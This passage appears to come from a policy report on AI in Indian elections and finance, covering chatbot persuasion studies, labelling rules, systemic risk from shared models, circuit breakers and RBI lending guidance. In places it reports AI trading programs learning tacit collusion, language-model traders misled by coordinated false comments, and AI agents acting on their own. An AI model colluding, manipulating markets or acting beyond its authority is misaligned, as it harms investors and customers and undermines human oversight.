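The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Donating real money is better evidence of persuasion than a rating on a scale, but it is still very different from switching parties.

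In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 replied. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Together with the one-month results, this suggests that a party would gain most from conversations in the last days before a vote, when opponents and fact-checkers have little time to respond.

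### Reaching the voter

The people in these experiments had signed up for paid online studies, and those in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Voters can ignore a party's chatbot, and those who choose to talk to it are likely to be supporters already, the group whose views changed least.

A chatbot's effect on a whole electorate is roughly the share of voters who talk to it multiplied by the average shift among them. If a party gets 1 voter in 100 to talk to its chatbot and they move by 10 points on average, support across the electorate rises by 0.1 points. An advertisement that moves people by half a point but reaches 60 per cent of voters raises it by 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, but a very persuasive chatbot may do less for a party than a mediocre advertisement if it reaches far fewer voters. Rival parties can also use chatbots, which would cancel out part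 of the effect.

Voters may be easier to reach with AI in India than in Britain. Hackenburg and colleagues note that Indian campaigns rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where a party can start a conversation with someone who never asked for one. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with voters.

Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. The companies that run them decide which positions their models will argue for, so they could influence voters without having to recruit them as users. This possibility fits Sitharaman's worry about unnoticed influence better than a party's chatbot does, but these experiments did not test it.

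### AI in Indian campaigns

Observers of Indian elections have mostly documented what campaigns produced, which is little evidence of whether it changed votes. In a policy paper, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) found that campaigners in the 2024 general election used AI to customise messages to voters and to spread propaganda and deceptive content on a larger scale than earlier campaigns could.

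Some of this content was open and even affectionate. The DMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, showed supporters an AI video of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018. Candidates also sent voters calls and videos in which a copy of the candidate's voice greeted each person by name. Other content was deceptive, such as fake videos of the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi. Criminals later used the same technique to make Sitharaman appear to endorse investment schemes.

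Foreign interference was also a concern. Rahul Batra, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, cites an April 2024 report in which Microsoft said it expected Chinese influence operations to target voters in India and other democracies with AI-generated content. The next month, OpenAI said it had stopped an Israeli company from using its models to write comments that criticised India's governing party and praised the opposition. OpenAI cut off some of this activity within a day and saw no sign that the operation had gained a meaningful audience.

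Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024, including India's. That total covers misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of political misinformation could have been higher. Meta also has an interest in reporting a low number. Fact-checkers cannot label a fake they fail to recognise, and they see little of what people send in private messages.

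AI videos remained part of Indian politics after 2024. Before the 2025 Bihar state election, the Congress party's state unit posted one showing Modi's late mother scolding him in a dream, and the Patna High Court ordered its removal.

### India's labelling rules

India now requires labels on much AI-made content. The electronics ministry's amended rules for online platforms took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered and that people could mistake for a real person or event, but exempt routine editing such as colour correction.

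Services that let people make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent marker of its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-made and use technical tools to check the answer. The ministry dropped an earlier proposal that labels cover at least a tenth of an image. It also cut the time for removing unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three.

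In October 2025, before the Bihar vote, the Election Commission told parties and candidates to mark AI-made campaign images and videos with a label covering at least 10 per cent of the visible area, and to name whoever was responsible for the content. It also told them to take down deceptive AI content within three hours of learning of it.

These rules suit the fake videos of actors, but they do not cover the kind of persuasion that the experiments measured. The platform rules apply to sound and pictures, and the chatbots used text. A party's chatbot could send a voter 300 words of dubious statistics on WhatsApp without needing a label. A chatbot that phones voters in a realistic human voice might fall under the rules, depending on how the ministry interprets them.

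Extending the labels to text might not achieve much. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, and Lin's participants changed their views even though they knew they were talking to a machine. A label still lets voters decide whether to have the conversation at all, which is a good reason to require one.

Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require such disclosure, limit political outreach, and make developers be open about what they train their models to do. A limit on outreach looks the most promising of these for India, because it would restrict how many voters a chatbot can contact, and the Election Commission already polices how parties campaign. The planned AI law could also address chatbots. The electronics minister had promised the government's consultation paper on the law by early November, but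 it was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

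## Failures that spread through the financial system

Sitharaman also worried about failures that nobody intends, unlike fraud, theft and propaganda, in which AI does its ordinary work badly at many firms at once. Prokerala quotes her as wanting to ensure that "innovation expands efficiency without bringing new forms of systemic fragility". AI could make the financial system more fragile in three ways: many firms may depend on one model or supplier, their models may react similarly to the same news, and a fault may repeat faster than people can stop it.

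### Many banks, one supplier

Malhotra (2026) said in *Winning in the AI Era*, a speech to bankers a month before the fest, that very few Indian banks will build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. Most will buy AI from vendors, and if a handful of models or vendors come to support much of the system's lending and trading, an error in one of them can affect many banks at once.

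A shared failure could begin with a routine update. Suppose a supplier changes its fraud-screening model, and every bank that uses it gets the new version within hours. If the new version mistakes salary payments for transfers through mule accounts, all those banks start blocking salaries on the same morning. None can switch quickly, because the alternatives run on the same underlying model or would take months to install. By the afternoon, customers of unaffected banks are short of money too, because the people who owe them rent or wages cannot pay.

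Sharing a model can make banks more likely to have failures on the same day, even if it makes no single bank less safe. Suppose that 20 banks each use a model that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, three or more banks have a failure on the same day only about one day in 1,000. If all 20 share one model, it fails for all of them on one day in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and a supervisor who inspected the banks one at a time would see no difference.

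India has already seen a failure of this type without AI. In March 2020, when the authorities restricted withdrawals from Yes Bank, a struggling private lender, the payment app PhonePe stopped working for about a day because it relied on that one bank for its UPI payments. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, at a cost of about $5.4 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. The RBI found minor disruptions at only ten Indian banks and non-bank lenders, and noted that few banks used CrowdStrike's product.

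The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies, including India's. Its report on monitoring AI (FSB, 2025) considers how critical a supplier's service is, how few firms provide it and how hard it would be to replace. To answer these questions, banks need to know what they are using, which can be difficult. *AI in Banking Promises Better Risk Control but New Systemic Faultlines* (Mishra, 2026) lists opaque vendors among the dangers. Two banks could buy from different vendors and still depend on the same model without knowing it.

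Malhotra asked banks to list every AI system they use, including those inside vendors' products, and to have a credible plan for leaving a vendor. If the RBI combined the lists, it could see which models many banks share. But exit plans are less useful when a failure hits many banks at once, because they would all be trying to move to the same few alternatives.

### Models that react alike

Firms with separate suppliers can still fail together if their models reach the same conclusions. Suppose a rumour spreads that a large lender is in trouble. Trading models at fifty funds read it and sell the lender's shares. The price falls, other models treat the fall as confirmation of the rumour, and funds that bought with borrowed money have to sell to repay their loans. Two studies from 2025 test parts of this scenario, with differing results.

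In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. They replaced the original participants, 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models: Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The traders dealt in one asset, worth either 0 or 100, whose price started at 50. They were told that private hints about its value were right 70 per cent of the time. In each round they saw the earlier trades and decided in advance how they would trade on a good hint and on a bad one. One trader then received a hint and traded, and the price adjusted. The models chose to buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one in 61 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 per cent for the professionals. In a second version,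 the price moved much more slowly because the party setting it could not tell whether there was any news. The models followed their hints in 97 per cent of decisions in that version, and the professionals in 51 per cent. The models did not herd in either version.

This sounds reassuring, but the models' explanations show that they often avoided herding by mistake. In nearly two-thirds of decisions they valued the asset from the hint alone, ignoring what the earlier trades revealed. In one round, sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. A model considering a bad hint reasoned that the asset still had a 30 per cent chance of being worth 100, so at 15.52 it was cheap. But the price already implied that the chance was only about 15.5 per cent, and a bad hint lowers it further:

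(0.3 × 0.155) / (0.3 × 0.155 + 0.7 × 0.845) ≈ 7 per cent.

The asset was worth about 7, so the model should have sold.

A trading firm would want to correct this mistake because it costs money. When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying others would be profitable, the models' average earnings in the second version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, and they herded in 47 per cent of decisions. The models may therefore stop acting independently once firms tune them for profit.

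Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the hints, which had been white and blue. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the older Claude model got every decision wrong, though the newer one handled the change. This is a small worry in normal times, but it matters more in a crisis, when familiar signals can change their meaning.

All four models are now old. Liu raises a more lasting limitation in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a conference discussion of the paper, which is that AI in real markets mostly works from public information. The experiment gave traders separate hints and tested whether they copied one another, but fifty models reading the same headline can all sell without any copying.

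Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied programs that learn to trade by trial and error, a different kind of AI. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the study with the same title, explains that the programs use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running score for each action it could take in each situation. The programs received private information about an asset's value and traded against one another repeatedly in a simulated market. They learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent.

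An example, not taken from the study, shows what they gain. Two traders know that a share priced at ₹100 is really worth ₹112, and each share that either of them buys raises the price by ₹1 for both. If they compete, each buys four shares, the price reaches ₹108, and each makes ₹4 per share, or ₹16. If they hold back and buy three each, the price stops at ₹106 and each makes ₹18. But a trader who buys four while the other buys three makes ₹20, so the traders should not keep holding back unless cheating is punished.

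Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs hold back anyway. When prices contain little random noise, an unexpected price move reveals that someone has traded too aggressively. The programs learn to respond by trading aggressively too, which wipes out the first trader's gain. In noisier markets, they learn a bias instead. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck gives that order a low score and stops trying it, so it never learns that large orders are profitable on average.

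In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion requires an agreement. This would matter to a prosecutor, but in the example the price is ₹2 further from the share's true value whatever the behaviour is called. A better reason for caution is that the programs practised against one another in a stable simulated market, while real markets change and contain many other traders. The harm is also more like a steady cost to other investors than a crash.

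The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The language models had general training and had never traded for profit, while the programs learned only from profit. In both studies, AI that pursued profit more effectively behaved in a more coordinated way.

Later work has tested the reaction to shared news directly. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. What remained was similar across models, and more so for the more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If each model's remaining behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average across N models is

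(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues put the variance for one model at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance. Seven models make only 21 pairs, which is weak evidence for a general rule about capability.

They then put models into a simulated market. With accurate information, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. In another run, every model received eight comments each round saying that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When the language models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. The test was harsh because the comments all agreed and told the models to trade on the lower value, but a criminal with a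 convincing fake announcement would be trying to create much the same conditions.

In contrast, *Machine Spirits* (2026) put six AI traders in a simpler market for 50 rounds and found that different language models behaved very differently, so mixing models may still help. Using several suppliers protects banks against an outage at one of them, but the results from Ross and colleagues suggest that it protects them much less against models that misread the news in the same way.

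### Errors at payment speed

In payments, an error can do widespread harm even if only one system makes it. Malhotra cited a figure of 24 billion UPI payments a month at the fest, which is about 9,300 a second. At that rate, a fault that corrupted 1 per cent of payments for ten minutes would affect about 56,000. If a manager needed an hour to find the cause and approve a shutdown, it would affect about 333,000.

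An automatic check could be much faster. Suppose a program compares one payment in every 1,000 with the customer's original instruction. It would check about nine payments a second and, with 1 per cent corrupted, find a bad one roughly every 11 seconds. If it raised the alarm after finding ten, it would take just under two minutes. By then about 10,000 payments would have gone wrong, which would leave many customers to compensate but is less than a fifth of the ten-minute total.

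Automated systems can also make a fault worse by reacting to it. UPI failed for several hours on 12 April 2025, and the NPCI traced the problem to banks' systems that flooded UPI with payment status checks. Slow replies can prompt more checks, which slow the replies further. The NPCI then limited how often banks could check. No AI was involved, but an AI agent that keeps retrying a failed payment could create the same loop, and a limit on retries would stop it.

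Other failures need a complete halt. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes. Staff were watching but could not identify the problem in time.

### How India's exchanges stop trading

India's stock exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since 2001. They trip when either of the two main indices, the Sensex or the Nifty 50, rises or falls far enough from the previous day's close:

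| Movement in the index | When it happens | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 1 pm | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 1 pm to 2.30 pm | 15 minutes |
| 10% | From 2.30 pm | None |
| 15% | Before 1 pm | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 15% | 1 pm to 2 pm | 45 minutes |
| 15% | From 2 pm | Rest of the day |
| 20% | Any time | Rest of the day |

The halt covers shares and share derivatives on every exchange, so traders cannot move to another one. Trading resumes with a short auction that collects orders and sets a single price. Many individual shares also have daily price limits of 2 to 20 per cent.

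Payments and loans have no equivalent of the index. Most investors can also wait 45 minutes, but a halt to all of UPI would do serious harm by itself, since people use it to buy food and medicine. A circuit breaker for AI should therefore stop the AI's authority to act and leave customers another way to pay or apply:

| Use of AI | What to measure | What to halt | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
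| An agent that makes payments | Payments and rupees per minute, share going to new recipients, mismatches with customers' instructions | The agent's power to pay | Payments that customers approve themselves |
| A model that blocks suspected fraud | Share of payments blocked, compared with the same hour on similar days | Automatic blocking | Older fixed rules and staff checks |
| A model that decides on loans | Approval rate, loan size, how often staff overturn its decisions | Automatic decisions | Decisions by staff |
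| One supplier's model at many banks | Similar alarms at several banks within minutes | The latest version | The previous version |

The comparison with similar days matters because payments surge on paydays and before festivals, and a fixed limit would trip when people most need the system. The last row also needs someone who can see alarms from many banks. A bank that sees only its own alarm may spend an hour looking for a local fault.

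In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model the expected harm from an AI agent as the chance of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. They use this model to prove that monitoring and intervention, even with a good circuit breaker, cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm. They conclude that firms and regulators should limit shared dependence on any single foundation model before any harm occurs.

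The proof assumes that nobody can intercept the irreversible action before it takes effect. That is true of an instant payment to a thief who withdraws the money at once, but not of a payment that the bank holds for an hour and can still cancel. This is another reason to hold suspicious payments briefly, although doing so does not address the risk of several banks sharing a model.

### Can a halt cause panic?

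Traders who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it comes, which can trigger it. This happened in China in January 2016, when a new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent. The two limits were so close that, after the first halt, investors hurried to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening.

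The reply is that China chose its limits badly. India's start higher and are further apart. A short pause can also help. During the American "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and the fall in a key futures market ended after an automatic five-second pause gave buyers time to return.

On 13 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, Indian stock trading stopped for 45 minutes after a 10 per cent fall, and the Sensex then recovered to finish the day 4 per cent up. Ten days later trading stopped again after a similar fall, but the index kept falling and finished 13 per cent down. India's record does not settle whether halts help, because nobody knows what would have happened on either day without one.

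Panic is a greater danger when a bank halts a service than when an exchange halts trading for 45 minutes. A depositor who cannot reach her savings may fear that the bank has failed and tell her neighbours, who then withdraw their own money. Banks therefore have good reason to keep halts narrow and to tell customers immediately which services still work. If a bank stops only its AI agent and customers can still make payments themselves, few will have reason to queue at a branch.

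### Duties that grow with size

International regulators have become more worried about AI in finance but have so far mostly offered advice. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, published eleven days before Sitharaman spoke, Bailey (2026) warned that markets remain vulnerable to a disorderly correction and cautioned about frontier AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the letter also points to growing leverage, or investment with borrowed money. The risks from AI and leverage could reinforce each other, since funds with large debts have the least time to wait for a mistaken fall in prices to reverse.

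In October the FSB finalised 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, Lai reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). They include board oversight, careful choice of models and human supervision, according to Orrick's summary of the draft, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB did not develop the draft to deal with risks from frontier models. Its presentation of the draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes it as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard.

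Practices for individual firms can make each firm more careful, but a board cannot learn from them how many competitors rely on the same model. In India, the Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC), which met in October, is the natural body to combine that information, because the firms answer to different regulators.

Malhotra proposed a principle for deciding which firms need the most attention. He told the fest that a young fintech firm may rightly fall outside the rules meant to keep banks sound. But once its payments, loans or users grow so much that a disruption at the firm could affect the financial system, it has duties beyond its own balance sheet and shareholders. He said such a firm must be "too significant to be careless". The phrase plays on "too big to fail", the label for banks so large that governments feel obliged to rescue them.

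He asked large firms to invest in systems that withstand faults, plans for operating during a disruption, and cybersecurity. He called these investments the price of a firm's scale. Sitharaman's argument that the public bears much of the risk from AI companies applies to these firms too. If an outage costs a payment company ₹10 million in fees but shops ₹1 billion in sales, the company will spend too little on preventing it unless a regulator makes it spend more.

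Malhotra did not say how large a firm must be before these duties apply. The NPCI has set a cap of 30 per cent on each UPI app's share of payments, but it has repeatedly postponed enforcement. At the end of 2024 it moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. In 2025 PhonePe and Google Pay were both above the cap, and together they handled about four-fifths of payments.

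## Who answers for an AI decision

Most AI mistakes in finance will harm individual customers without disturbing the financial system. For those cases, Sitharaman said that AI may assist judgement while responsibility stays "human and institutional". Malhotra had told bankers much the same in August, saying that the bank, not its algorithm, is ultimately responsible for a decision, as Raj (2026) reported in *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*.

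This principle binds a bank only if somebody can make the bank explain a decision, correct it or pay for the damage. The RBI has been working on rules for AI since December 2024 and finalised part of that work on 3 December 2026.

### The FREE-AI report

The RBI began by appointing an eight-member committee to design a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, or FREE-AI. Its members came from universities, government, a law firm, HDFC Bank, Microsoft and the RBI itself. The RBI published the committee's report in August 2025 (RBI, 2025).

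The committee set out seven principles: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, understandable design, and safety. On accountability, it wrote that firms remain answerable for what their AI does, however autonomous the system is. Some of the principles can conflict. Under "people first", humans have the final say, while under "innovation over restraint", firms should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. A lender that has an officer check every refusal, for example, follows the first principle but gives up some of the second.

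Of the 26 recommendations, 13 promote AI, for example through shared data, cheaper computing power and Indian-built models, and 13 address its risks. To manage those risks, the committee recommends that each firm adopt a board-approved AI policy, list its AI systems and update the list every six months, report AI incidents, and describe its use of AI in its annual report. It also recommends that independent experts audit high-risk systems, and it classes credit decisions as high-risk.

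The committee says a firm must always compensate customers for their losses, but if it had followed the recommended safeguards, supervisors should let it fix a first failure before penalising it. The committee reasons that AI will sometimes make mistakes even when firms are careful, and that firms which expect a fine for every error will hide errors or avoid AI. The weakness is that a "first failure" in a lending model could affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

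The RBI also surveyed 612 banks and other financial firms between February and May 2025, together holding close to 90 per cent of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, or 21 per cent, were using or developing AI. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks were. Most firms with AI relied on fairly simple systems, and of the 583 applications in use or under development, 13.7 per cent (about 80) dealt with credit decisions. Few firms had the controls that accountability needs:

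| Practice | Share of the 127 firms with AI |
|---|---|
| Test for bias and fairness | 35% |
| Keep a human in the loop | 28% |
| Keep audit logs | 18% |
| Use tools that show which factors drove a result | 15% |
| Audit their AI regularly | 14% |

Eighteen per cent is about 23 firms. Without a log, a lender may be unable to work out why its model turned somebody down, and then nobody can properly answer for the decision. These figures are more than 18 months old, and both AI use and the controls on it have probably grown since.

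The report binds nobody. It recommends, and the RBI chooses what to adopt.

### The guidance on model risk

The RBI has gone furthest on model risk management, the checks a financial firm makes on a model to find errors and assign responsibility for them. Its first draft, in 2024, covered only models used in lending, according to PSU Watch's *RBI proposes regulatory principles for management of model risks in credit*. In June 2026 it published a much broader draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), and took comments until 24 July. It issued the final version on 3 December, as EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reported.

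The draft defines a model by what it is used for. Even a spreadsheet counts if a lender uses it to set interest rates. Each model has four roles attached to it:

- The developer designs, trains and documents the model.
- The owner makes sure it suits its purpose and follows the rules.
- The validator, who must be independent of the developer, the owner and the users, tests whether it works.
- The approver decides whether it may go into service.

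The risk committee of the firm's board approves high-risk models. A firm should not use any model that is missing from its inventory, which lists each model's purpose, its links to other models and the people responsible for it. The firm keeps each entry for at least ten years after the model is retired. Models are validated before deployment, after any material change and periodically in between.

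A firm that buys a model must test it independently, even if the vendor supplies a certificate. The contract should give the firm enough technical documentation to do this, and give both the firm and the RBI a right to audit. If the vendor will not disclose enough, the firm should limit what it uses the model for. This rule is sensible but hard for a rural co-operative bank to follow, because the bank has little chance of validating a frontier AI company's language model or persuading the company to change its contract.

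For AI models, the draft also requires that people be able to override, suspend or switch them off. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) describes this as a ban on running any AI model that the firm cannot shut down immediately. According to EconoTimes, the final version keeps the main features: approval of high-risk models by the board's risk committee, independent validation, human oversight, and the firm's accountability for every model it uses.

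The draft guidance does more to protect banks from their models than to protect customers. The RBI (2026) said it released the draft because of the financial, operational, compliance and reputational risks to the firms themselves. Only one of the draft's 64 paragraphs deals with complaints. Under the same paragraph, firms should not use any model that harms consumers. Firms cannot follow this literally, because every lending model turns down some people who would have repaid. A workable rule would specify how much of this harm is acceptable, or at least require the model to do no worse than the loan officers it replaces.

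The draft guidance is also less binding than a regulation. It uses "should" throughout, and the RBI's binding directions override it wherever the two conflict. A bank that skips a step may not have broken a rule, but RBI inspectors can still fault its risk management.

The third piece, an AI governance framework for the whole financial sector, does not exist yet. Malhotra told the fest on 10 September that the RBI was working towards one. The December guidance says further requirements for AI may follow, but gives no timetable.

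### SEBI's rule on responsibility

SEBI has a shorter rule with more legal force. In February 2025 it amended its regulations for market intermediaries, such as brokers and investment advisers, to make any firm that uses AI tools solely responsible for the security and privacy of investors' data, the output of the tools it relies on, and compliance with the law. The rule applies whether the firm built the tool or bought it, and no matter how little the firm uses it.

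If a broker's AI recommends an unsuitable share, the broker therefore cannot send the investor to the software company. The broker may still recover the money from the software company under the contract between the two firms. The rule helps the investor because she knows the broker and may never learn who made the software.

The rule does not require the firm to explain a recommendation, have a person review it or test the tool beforehand. It also does not cover lending, which the RBI regulates. In June 2025, SEBI consulted on guidelines for the responsible use of AI, as the RBI committee noted.

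### A refused loan

Suppose a woman who sells cloth from a market stall asks a bank for ₹80,000 to buy stock before Diwali. The bank's model scores her application using her credit record and UPI receipts, and rejects it. The rejection is a mistake, because her QR code was damaged and her customers paid through her husband's for two months, so the model counted almost no sales for her in that time.

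The bank's inventory names the model's owner, validator and approver, and the risk committee should have approved the model if the bank rated it high-risk. But these people are responsible for the model as a whole, and none of them answers for the decision to refuse the trader. The owner can show that the model works well on average without ever having heard of her.

The trader may never learn that a model was involved. The June draft asks firms to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and to let them switch to a human on request, but this provision is about models that have an interface with customers, such as chatbots. It is doubtful at best that it covers a model that scores application forms out of the customer's sight.

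No text requires an officer to review a loan refusal before it goes out. The draft calls for "robust human oversight" but lets the bank choose the form. An officer could approve each decision ("human in the loop") or monitor overall results and step in when something looks wrong ("human on the loop"). A bank that uses the second method for small loans would be following the guidance.

India already has a stricter rule for some applicants. The RBI has long told banks that only someone above branch level should reject a loan application from a member of the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, communities that have historically faced severe discrimination, and that this person should state the reasons. A similar rule for refusals by AI would be easy to write but expensive to follow for loans as small as the trader's.

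She has a better claim to a reason. Since 2007 the RBI has required banks to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan application, whatever the size of the loan, with no exception for AI. The separate code for most non-bank lenders, which make many small online loans, has not generally included this duty. How much a reason helps her depends on how specific it is.

One common tool, called SHAP, can produce a specific reason. It takes the gap between an applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the factors that caused it. Say that the average applicant scores 640 and the bank lends at 620 or above. The two poor months cost the trader 45 points, an existing loan costs her 10, and nine years at the same stall earn her 20:

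640 − 45 − 10 + 20 = 605.

She misses by 15 points, and the poor months are clearly the main reason. If the bank writes that her income is "insufficient or irregular", it has arguably met its duty, but she cannot do anything with the letter. If it writes that it saw almost no receipts in June and July, she knows to bring her husband's bank statement. Without the 45-point penalty she would score 650 and get the loan. (In a complex model the factors interact, so correcting one would not add back exactly the points it had cost.)

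Banks may object that giving specific reasons would help fraudsters learn to fake the factors the model uses. That is a fair reason to keep the exact weights secret, but a weak one for withholding the main factor, which a determined fraudster could work out from a few trial applications.

The RBI's draft defines explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results in an understandable way. Each firm sets its own threshold, and the main purpose is for the firm itself to understand and control the model, so a bank could meet the standard and still send the trader a useless letter.

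A loan applicant who wants to appeal starts with the bank. Under the RBI draft, a bank's complaints system should also handle complaints about consumer-facing models. If the bank rejects her complaint or does not answer within 30 days, she can normally go to the RBI's ombudsman for free. But when the RBI merged its ombudsman schemes in 2021, it excluded disputes about a lender's commercial judgement, and whether to lend to someone is clearly a commercial judgement. She would do better to complain that the bank gave her no proper reason, because that is a failure of service.

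Since the RBI finalised its guidance, none of these steps depends on a draft any more. They differ a good deal in force:

| Step | What exists | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank can identify the model and its owner | Inventory | Guidance |
| The trader learns that a model scored her | Disclosure for AI that customers interact with | Nobody has clearly written it for scoring models |
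| A person reviews her refusal | Oversight of the model in general | Guidance; nobody has written a right to individual review |
| She gets the main reason in writing | RBI rule of 2007 | Binding on banks |
| She complains to the bank | Complaints system | Binding; its extension to AI models is guidance |
| She appeals outside the bank | RBI ombudsman | Binding scheme, but probably closed to a dispute over the refusal itself |
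| The bank reconsiders with corrected data | Nothing specific | Nobody has written it |

Sitharaman wanted review, explanation and appeal to become stronger as the harm increases. By that measure, the trader has a decent right to an explanation, a weak right to appeal and no right to a review.

The RBI committee's advice on small loans could weaken her position further. The committee suggests lighter compliance for AI that lends to people who have had little access to credit, and gives loans under ₹100,000 as an example. The aim is good, since a bank that must spend heavily on checking a model may not bother with loans this small. But ₹80,000 can be a whole season's stock for a stallholder, so loan size is a poor guide to how much a wrong refusal hurts.

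### How well people catch AI's errors

On 7 August 2026, Chief Economic Adviser Nageswaran said that humans must remain in the loop and that AI must not become "a tool or a filter for exclusion", according to ANI's *India Needs Proactive AI Safety in Finance* (2026). IANS reports that he pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting on their own and doubted that the financial sector would have time to react once a risk materialised. He also expected AI to judge creditworthiness far better than lenders do now.

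Keeping a human in the loop only helps if the human notices when the AI is wrong. Experiments suggest that people often don't.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, is the closest to the trader's case. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override the AI.

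Researchers at the University of Washington found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with AI recommendations that favoured no race, people chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people also favoured candidates of that race, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

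Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In a German study from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

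Training did not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a course of about 20 hours on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors scored 85 per cent on average, while those who received wrong advice in three cases scored 73 per cent. The trial was small, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

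Two of these studies come from medicine, so their results may not apply to loan officers. The planted errors were also far more common than errors from a good lending model would be. That probably makes the results too optimistic, because people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. An officer who has seen the model get 200 files right has little reason to study the next one closely. She may also have to explain to her manager why she overrode the model, but not why she agreed with it.

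The RBI's guidance tells firms to address both decision fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. The June draft adds that reviewers need enough expertise to challenge a model, but it contains no provision for firms to measure whether their reviewers catch errors.

Banks can still have good reason to keep people in the process. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to gain when the people were better at the task than the AI. An officer is unlikely to add much by rereading the model's data, but can add information the model lacked by telephoning the trader and hearing about the damaged QR code. Calling the customer helps with false alarms in fraud detection for the same reason.

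Human reviewers can also cause the unfairness. In the European study, participants' own biases still affected their choices when the AI was fair. Malhotra has argued that AI can approve borrowers whom people would have turned down, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. If the trader has no collateral and no formal accounts, a model that uses her UPI receipts may well be her best chance of a loan, and an officer who can overrule every approval could take that chance away.

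### Roles, samples and liability

A bank acting on these results would start by making one person answerable for decisions as well as models. For example, the head of small-business lending could answer for every small-business loan the bank refuses, with the power to suspend the model and the staff to handle appeals. Blaming the officer who handled the file makes sense only if she had the time, information and authority to disagree with the model. If she had two minutes for each file, whoever set that target is responsible.

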